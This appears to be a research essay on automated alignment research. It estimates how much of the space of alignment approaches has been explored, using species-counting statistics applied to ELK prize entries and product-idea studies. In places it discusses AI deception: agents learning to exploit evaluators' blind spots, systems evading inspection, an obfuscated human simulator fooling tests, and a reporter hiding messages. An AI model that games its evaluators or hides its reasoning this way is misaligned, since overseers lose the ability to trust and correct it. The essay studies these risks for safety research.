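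Results depend heavily on the choice of score, even for problems with good tests. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve a model on a single test of whether it followed instructions hidden in its data, the best method closed 71% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. On two other tests of the same weakness, it closed only 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Using several tests at once helped, but only up to a point. In the audit for deception, the method with the highest benchmark score was no safer than one from the middle of the ranking.

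Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why such problems are worse in alignment than in most research. Developers can measure a model's abilities directly, change the training and measure again, but they cannot safely test whether a very capable AI would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the system they are worried about. Experts can be consistently wrong in that judgement, and an agent trained to win their approval will learn to make the mistakes they don't notice.

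ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge describes an extreme case, in which the direct translator and the human simulator get the same training score. A thousand agents searching for the highest score would have no reason to prefer the direct translator, which is the honest one. Calculating PGR also requires correct answers, both to score the test and to set the ceiling. The researchers had these answers because the strong model in their experiment was far less capable than they were, but people supervising a more capable AI would lack them for the questions that matter most.

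Most of the approaches that Hubinger compared in 2020 are also hard to score. A half-hour training run cannot show whether relaxed adversarial training would prevent deception in a system that can recognise and evade inspection. Chen and colleagues expect a related problem when failures appear only after an AI has worked for days. Experiments would then take so long that agents could try far fewer ideas, and alignment might improve more slowly than abilities that are easier to measure.

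Agents could instead ask people or other models to judge proposals in advance, but these judgements can be misleading. In a 2025 follow-up to the study of repeated ideas, Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 experts carry out ideas written by either a model or a person. Once reviewers could see the results, ratings fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the people's. Models acting as judges may also miss the same flaws as the models that wrote the proposals. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten AI-written papers that all conclude a new system is safe. If the papers all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, together they provide little more evidence than a single paper.

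They add that judging whether a body of research is broad enough is itself a hard-to-check task. A team of agents could report that it had covered the space of approaches, and the people reading the report might be no better able to judge that than the agents were.

Wen and colleagues hope that progress on weak-to-strong supervision will help with tasks that people cannot score well, such as planning a research project. If a method reliably gets good judgement from a strong model using weak supervision, developers could use it to train agents on these tasks. They would still have to show that the method works on them, which requires some way to recognise good answers.

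Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on research problems that people solved after the model's training cutoff. The researchers would know the outcome but the agents would not, so the researchers could check whether an agent picked a productive direction or dismissed the one that worked. This could measure agents' judgement on questions where no score is available when a choice has to be made. The test would cover only problems that people eventually solved, so it could not show how agents would judge an approach unlike any that has succeeded so far.

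## Estimating how much of the space has been searched

Researchers told AE Studio in 2024 that they thought their field had not covered the plausible approaches. Counting how often the same ideas recur would give evidence beyond opinion. Ecologists surveying a forest use repeat sightings this way to judge how complete their species list is. If nearly every animal they catch belongs to a species already on the list, they have probably found most of the common ones, but if most belong to new species, the list is far from complete. The same reasoning works for ideas, as long as someone can decide when two ideas are the same.

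### Three estimators

The simplest method compares two samples. *Calculating Waterfowl Abundance on the Basis of Banding Returns* (Lincoln, 1930) proposed estimating the number of wild ducks in North America by banding some and counting how many of the banded ducks hunters shot in the next season. Suppose hunters report shooting 600 of 5,000 banded ducks, or 12%. If they shoot 5 million ducks in total, that should also be about 12% of the population, so the population is about 42 million.

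Biologists call this the Lincoln–Petersen method, and it can be applied to two lists of alignment approaches:

estimated total = (length of list 1 × length of list 2) ÷ number of approaches on both

Suppose one researcher lists 20 approaches, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second researcher found half of the first one's approaches, so presumably found half of all approaches. The total is then 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together the two lists contain 25 different approaches, so about five are missing from both.

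The second method needs only one sample. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, credits its main formula to Alan Turing, who had suggested it several years earlier. If a sample contains N animals, and f₁ species have turned up exactly once, then:

chance that the next animal belongs to a new species ≈ f₁ ÷ N

To see why, imagine shuffling the order in which the animals were caught. The last one caught was a new species only if no other animal in the sample belongs to its species. This is true of f₁ of the N animals, so the chance that the last catch was new is f₁ ÷ N, and the chance for the next catch should be about the same. If 100 contest entries fall into 30 families, and 12 of those families have a single entry, the next entry has about a 12% chance of starting a new family.

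The Good–Turing formula does not give the number of missing families. The remaining 12% could belong to ten families or ten thousand. The statistician Anne Chao published a way to get a minimum number in 1984, now known as Chao1. It also uses f₂, the number of families seen exactly twice:

estimated total = families seen + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Chao and Colwell (2017) show in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* how a formula of this kind follows from Good and Turing's work. Suppose six families in the example have two entries each.

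1. All the unseen families together have a 12% chance of supplying the next entry.
2. Good and Turing's theory estimates the average chance for a single family seen once as 2 × f₂ ÷ (N × f₁), which is 12 ÷ 1,200, or 1%.
3. An unseen family is presumably no more common than a family seen once, so each has at most a 1% chance.
4. It takes at least 12 such families to make up 12%, so the total is at least 42.

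The contest has therefore found at most 71% of the families (30 of 42), although those families would supply about 88% of future entries. Both percentages could be called coverage. The second is usually higher because it gives more weight to popular families, and it barely reflects rare ideas.

Chao1 gives only a minimum because unseen families may be much rarer than those seen once. Efron and Thisted (1976) faced this problem when they estimated how many words Shakespeare knew but did not use. His works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 appear twice. From these counts, Chao1 gives a minimum of 23,800 unused words. Efron and Thisted's more elaborate method gave at least 35,000, and they wrote that no upper bound is possible.

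*Estimating the Number of Classes* (Mao and Lindsay, 2007) proves a general version of this. A sample can't distinguish a population with no unseen species from one with a vast number of species so rare that they almost never appear. Any method whose upper limits hold at the stated confidence level for every population must therefore often give infinity as the limit. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* avoids this by assuming that every species has at least some minimum probability. Such a minimum seems hard to justify for alignment approaches, since the best one might occur to only one person in a million.

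### Repetition in 1,368 product ideas

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, used repetition to estimate how many ideas people could have for new products and businesses. They collected 1,368 ideas from students, some of them mid-career professionals, on five courses. Each person typically submitted five ideas without seeing anyone else's. One idea was "Airplane Dating", a service that would seat single people together on flights.

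Deciding which ideas were the same took more work than collecting them. The five sets contained about 200,000 pairs of ideas, and having three people judge each pair for 15 seconds would have taken about 2,500 hours. Kornish and Ulrich instead gave each of 230 raters a list of about 75 ideas and asked them to group those that were similar and those that were essentially identical. The lists overlapped, so each pair appeared on about four lists on average. They counted two ideas as identical if at least 70% of the raters who saw both said they were.

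By that standard, there was little repetition. Between 87% and 96% of the ideas in each set were distinct. Kornish and Ulrich then estimated the total with a formula that assumes every idea is equally likely:

distinct ideas found = T × (1 − e^(−N/T))

Here N is the number of ideas submitted and T is the number that exist. One set had 290 ideas for products for college students, 271 of them distinct. These numbers give an estimate for T of about 2,100, with a 95% interval from about 1,300 to 3,300. Allowing for some ideas being more popular than others raised the estimate to about 2,300.

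They repeated the analysis with broader groups. A computer arranged the ideas in a tree by similarity, and cutting the tree at different heights produced groups of different sizes. Ideas in a medium-sized group met the same specific need, such as carrying small items while travelling, and those in a large group shared a general category, such as travel. The table shows how many groups of each size the students found, out of the estimated total.

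| Ideas for | Submitted | Distinct ideas | Specific needs | General categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New businesses | 232 | 220 of 2,268 (10%) | 110 of 158 (70%) | 69 of 82 (84%) |
| Web-based products | 249 | 238 of 2,839 (8%) | 133 of 201 (66%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |
| Student products, 2008 | 290 | 271 of 2,334 (12%) | 147 of 225 (65%) | 88 of 103 (85%) |
| Student products, 2009 | 286 | 267 of 2,205 (12%) | 147 of 228 (64%) | 98 of 112 (88%) |
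| Classroom technology | 311 | 271 of 1,192 (23%) | 99 of 116 (85%) | 62 of 69 (90%) |

In most of the sets, the students had found about a tenth of the ideas but more than four fifths of the categories. Both figures are equally valid, but they may be useful for different purposes. A company looking for a product to sell may care about individual ideas, while one planning its research may care about categories. Similarly, the claims that people have and haven't explored most alignment approaches can both be true if the first refers to families of approaches and the second to training procedures.

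The estimates also depend on how strictly the raters define "identical". When Kornish and Ulrich required only half of the raters to agree that ideas were identical, the same 290 student products included 252 distinct ideas instead of 271. Putting 252 into the same formula gives a total of about 1,000, less than half the original estimate.

The two courses on student products had the same instructions and produced many of the same themes. About 5% of the ideas in each set involved bathrooms, for example. But the 2008 group had many ideas about cycling and the 2009 group had almost none. Someone who saw only the 2009 ideas might have thought cycling was a gap nobody wanted to fill.

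Kornish and Ulrich had other participants rate each idea. In five of their ten tests, ideas from larger groups of similar ideas got significantly higher ratings. Ideas from smaller groups did not do significantly better in any test. This may be because many people think of a product when many people want it, which need not apply to alignment. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the best approach is one nobody has found.

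### An estimate from the ELK prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest is one of the few searches for alignment approaches with published counts by family. ARC listed 29 winning entries in six families, which had 16, 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1 entries. ARC did not use these counts to estimate how many families were missing, so the calculation below is only an illustration.

Two families have one entry each, so f₁ = 2, and one family has two, so f₂ = 1. The Good–Turing formula gives 2 ÷ 29, or about a 7% chance that another winning entry would start a new family. Chao1 gives an estimated total of 6 + 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 8 families, so the winners would have covered about three quarters of them.

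These numbers are fragile because they depend on three small families. Good warned that his results are more reliable when f₁ is large, and here it is 2. If one more person had won with a proposal based on continuity, f₁ would be 1 and f₂ would be 2, so the estimated total would fall from 8 to about 6 and the search would look almost finished.

The result also depends on how entries are grouped into families. In ARC's largest family, another AI uses the reporter's answers to do one of several tasks, and each task could count as a separate family. ARC did not publish how many entries used each task, so the two splits in the table are hypothetical.

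| Grouping | Family sizes | Families seen | Chance that the next is new | Chao1 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's own | 16, 6, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 7% | 8 |
| Largest family split 10, 4, 2 | 10, 6, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 8 | 7% | 9 |
| Largest family split 14, 1, 1 | 14, 6, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 14% | 16 |
| Compression merged with using fewer activations | 16, 8, 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 7% | 6 |

The last row merges two families that ARC described as similar. This merge leaves no family with exactly two entries, so the total comes from a version of Chao1 for that case, which adds f₁ × (f₁ − 1) ÷ 2. Reasonable groupings of the same 29 entries give totals from 6 to 16 families. If every entry counted as its own family, the estimated chance that the next entry would belong to a new family would be 100%.

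The counts also leave out three prizes. If one went to the seventh prize-winning strategy, for which ARC named no winner, and the other two went to the largest family, the Chao1 estimate would be between 11 and 12 families.

The rest of ARC's results provide a partial check on these estimates. ARC described 17 strategies under separate headings, of which seven won prizes, three received honourable mentions and seven were listed as other proposals. One of the other proposals would train the reporter in simulations, where the researchers know what happened. Another would train several reporters and keep those that agree with each other. The estimate of 8 families from the winning entries was therefore too low even for the ideas that ARC had already received. This was due to the sample rather than the formula, which estimated only how many kinds of *winning* entry there were because ARC's judging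 had removed the others.

### What overlap can hide

Lincoln noticed that the share of banded ducks that hunters shot depended on where and when they were banded. He banded ducks during the shooting season near Browning, Illinois, in one of the country's busiest hunting areas. Hunters shot more than 24% of them, about twice the national average. Using that figure for the whole continent would cut the population estimate from 42 million ducks to about 21 million, because the same birds were easy to band and easy to shoot.

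Shared reading has the same effect on ideas. Suppose there are 60 approaches, and two researchers independently list 20 and 15 of them. Their lists should share about 5 (20 × 15 ÷ 60), and the formula would correctly give 60. Now suppose both have read the same survey, which raises the overlap to 10. The formula then gives 30. The researchers have found 25 approaches between them, which they would think was 83% of the total when it was 42%.

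If the overlap is r times what chance would produce, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is the true total divided by r. Positive dependence between searchers makes r greater than 1, so the space looks smaller and the search more complete than they are.

Even researchers who have never met or read the same things will overlap too much if some ideas are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 approaches, 20 easy to find and 80 hard, and two researchers each have a 50% chance of listing each easy one and a 2.5% chance of listing each hard one. On average, each lists 10 easy approaches and 2 hard ones. Their lists share about five, nearly all easy, so the estimate is about 12 × 12 ÷ 5, or 29, when the true total is 100.

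Copying also distorts the Chao1 estimate. In the earlier example, 12 families had one entry and 6 had two, which gave an estimated total of 42. If three more people each copy the only entry in a different family, 9 families have one entry and 9 have two. The estimate falls to between 34 and 35, although the copies provide no information about what else there is to find.

In the extreme case, this makes a search look complete. If every family has at least two entries, f₁ is zero, so the Good–Turing formula puts the chance of finding a new family at zero and Chao1 adds nothing to the total. A swarm of AI agents that collapses onto a few families can quickly produce such data even if it has left most of the space unsearched.

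Dependence can also make the space look larger than it is. People who know what others have proposed may deliberately choose something else, as contestants do when they expect a prize for novelty, and so produce fewer repeats than independent searchers would. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they gave each of nine agents a different starting direction. For most alignment searches, shared reading is probably the stronger influence, but nobody has measured either effect.

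A contest's rules affect which proposals the estimate covers. For example, ARC discouraged proposals based only on better data, so repetition among the winners provides very little information about how many such proposals exist.

People also discard many of their ideas before anyone else sees them. Kornish and Ulrich simulated one form of this, in which a person asked for five ideas won't submit the same one twice, and found that it barely changed their results. Other kinds of filtering could matter more. Withholding ideas that seem too obvious removes repeats and makes the space look larger, while withholding ideas that seem too strange removes families with only one entry and makes it look smaller. If one of the two entrants with an ELK family to themselves had not entered, Chao1 would have given between 5 and 6 families instead of 8.

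Finally, an estimate covers only ideas that people like those sampled could have. Kornish and Ulrich define the size of a space as the number of distinct ideas that an unlimited number of comparable people would eventually produce. They point out that schoolchildren, engineers and surgeons would have different ideas for surgical instruments. Asking ten thousand more schoolchildren would help complete the list of schoolchildren's ideas, but would probably add few that require knowing how to perform surgery.

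### Ideas that nobody has conceived

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that whole scientific communities regularly miss important ideas. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. This is a good reason to believe the theory only if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford found that past scientists had repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence at the time supported them about as well as the theories they held. He concluded that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too.

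One of Stanford's main examples is heredity. Charles Darwin suggested that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive cells and form the corresponding parts of the child. On this theory, the parent's features help to produce the child's. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might instead resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. Counting the ideas that recurred among Darwin and his colleagues would not have revealed this gap, because an idea that nobody can yet think of cannot appear in the sample.

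A common reply is that science has changed too much for these examples to apply to the present. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach pointed out that science has grown exponentially, so most scientific work is recent. A few dozen people studying heredity in the nineteenth century could easily miss something that many thousands of biologists with far better instruments would find. Stanford answered that modern scientists depend on peer review and competitive grants, which discourage them from pursuing unusual theories. The disagreement is partly about whether the extra scientists search independently, and the estimators also depend on this.

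The reply is harder to use for alignment because the field is young and fairly small, and many of its researchers have read the same few texts. The field also keeps adding families of approaches, such as inoculation prompting in 2025.

Overlooked ideas matter less for a design than for a theory. If scientists overlook the true theory, the one they accept is false, but engineers who find a method that works don't need to know how many others there were. Approaches nobody has thought of matter when every known method has failed and someone concludes that alignment is impossible, or when a developer uses a poor method because it seems to be the best available.

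### Ruling out whole regions

Another way to cover part of a space is to show that nothing in it can work. A proof or counterexample that applies to every approach with a certain property also rules out approaches that nobody has proposed yet. Overlap between searchers doesn't affect this method, because it doesn't involve estimating coverage from the number of repeats.

ARC's response to one group of ELK entries shows how this works. The entrants hoped to recognise a human simulator, a reporter that outputs what a person would believe, by examining its internals. They reasoned that such a reporter must contain a model of how people think, so it should be easy to adapt to make other predictions about people. Some entries proposed training another model to make these predictions from the reporter's internal activity. Others proposed measuring how much the reporter must change to make them,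 or looking for structural similarities with a known model of human behaviour.

ARC answered all of these with one counterexample. Programmers can obfuscate a program, or scramble it so that it gives the same outputs but is very hard to understand or adapt. Training might produce an obfuscated human simulator that is useless for any other prediction, and the tests would then fail to identify it. The same argument defeated two proposals that penalised reporters for being easy to adapt to other predictors.

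The counterexample rules out this region only if the human simulator is so much simpler and faster than the honest reporter that it keeps its advantage even after obfuscation. ARC's worst-case standard requires only that this could plausibly happen, so the counterexample does not show how often training would produce obfuscated networks.

ARC's counterexample to the largest family of winners is weaker because it assumes that a reporter can efficiently hide messages in its choice of imaginary world. If a reporter can do this, the counterexample also defeats any undiscovered members of that family, so it doesn't matter how many there are. Otherwise, that part of the space is still open.

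A mathematical proof is more certain, but it also depends on its premises. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues does not cover methods that can distinguish between agents that do equally well in training, and Thornley's theorems about shutdown do not cover agents that violate one of his assumptions. Researchers can use premises like these to see where an approach might still work.

Elimination also doesn't show what percentage of the approach space has been searched. A proof might rule out every method that relies only on the model's behaviour, but without a way to measure both what has been ruled out and what remains, nobody can say whether that is a tenth of the space or nearly all of it. Elimination is therefore most informative when the categories cover every possible method. For example, every method either uses a model's internals or doesn't, so if a proof rules out those that don't,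 any solution must use them.

### A better way to measure coverage

A search designed to measure coverage, rather than to find good ideas, would first need groups that work in isolation. Organisers could recruit perhaps ten groups with different training, such as machine learning researchers, economists, biologists and lawyers, and give each a short, plain statement of the problem. The groups would not communicate until they had submitted everything. AI agents could form some of the groups, but ten copies of one model should not count as ten groups. A few extra groups could read a standard survey of alignment research first. Comparing how much their ideas overlap with how much the ideas of similar groups that hadn't read it overlap would show how much shared reading makes the space look smaller.

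The organisers would also have to write the categories and the rules for applying them before seeing any proposals. Otherwise they could make the space look larger or smaller by splitting or merging families afterwards, as the ELK figures show. They should use at least three levels of detail (broad direction, family and specific procedure) and report a separate estimate for each. Some proposals will not fit any category, so the organisers also need a rule for when to create a new one. For example, two leftover proposals might form a new category if they share a central idea and one counterexample would defeat both.

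Next, raters would match the duplicates without knowing which group had written each proposal or whether anyone thought it was good. Comparing all 19,306 pairs in a contest with 197 entries would take about 240 hours if three people each spent 15 seconds on every pair. Kornish and Ulrich's procedure would make the task practical. They needed about 40 raters, most of them for less than an hour, to sort 232 product ideas. Alignment proposals are longer and harder to understand, so sorting them would take more time and require raters who know the subject. The organisers should report how the results change when they require 50% agreement instead of 70%.

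The analysis should then count each family once per group, however many members of the group proposed it. Chao and Colwell recommend a similar approach for animals that live in flocks or herds, where individuals are hard to count separately. Their version of the formula uses the number of families found by exactly one group (Q₁) and by exactly two (Q₂), with T groups in total:

estimated total = families found + ((T − 1) ÷ T) × Q₁² ÷ (2 × Q₂)

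Suppose ten groups find 20 families, eight of them found by only one group and four by exactly two. The formula adds 0.9 × 64 ÷ 8, or about 7, for an estimated total of at least 27. The next group should find Q₁ ÷ T = 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 new families on average. Another of Chao and Colwell's formulas predicts that reaching 90% of the estimated total would take nine or ten more groups.

The organisers could test these predictions by recruiting more groups. If the next five found about as many new families as the estimate implied, that would be some evidence that the method works for groups like these. If a group from an unfamiliar discipline found far more, the first ten were probably too similar to one another.

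The organisers should publish every proposal, including duplicates, misunderstandings and rejected ones, with the reasons for each rejection. The estimates depend most on families of proposals that turned up once or twice, and a list of winners leaves many of those out. A full record would also let other researchers regroup the proposals and repeat the calculation. If someone later found a mistake in a counterexample, they could reopen every proposal it had ruled out.
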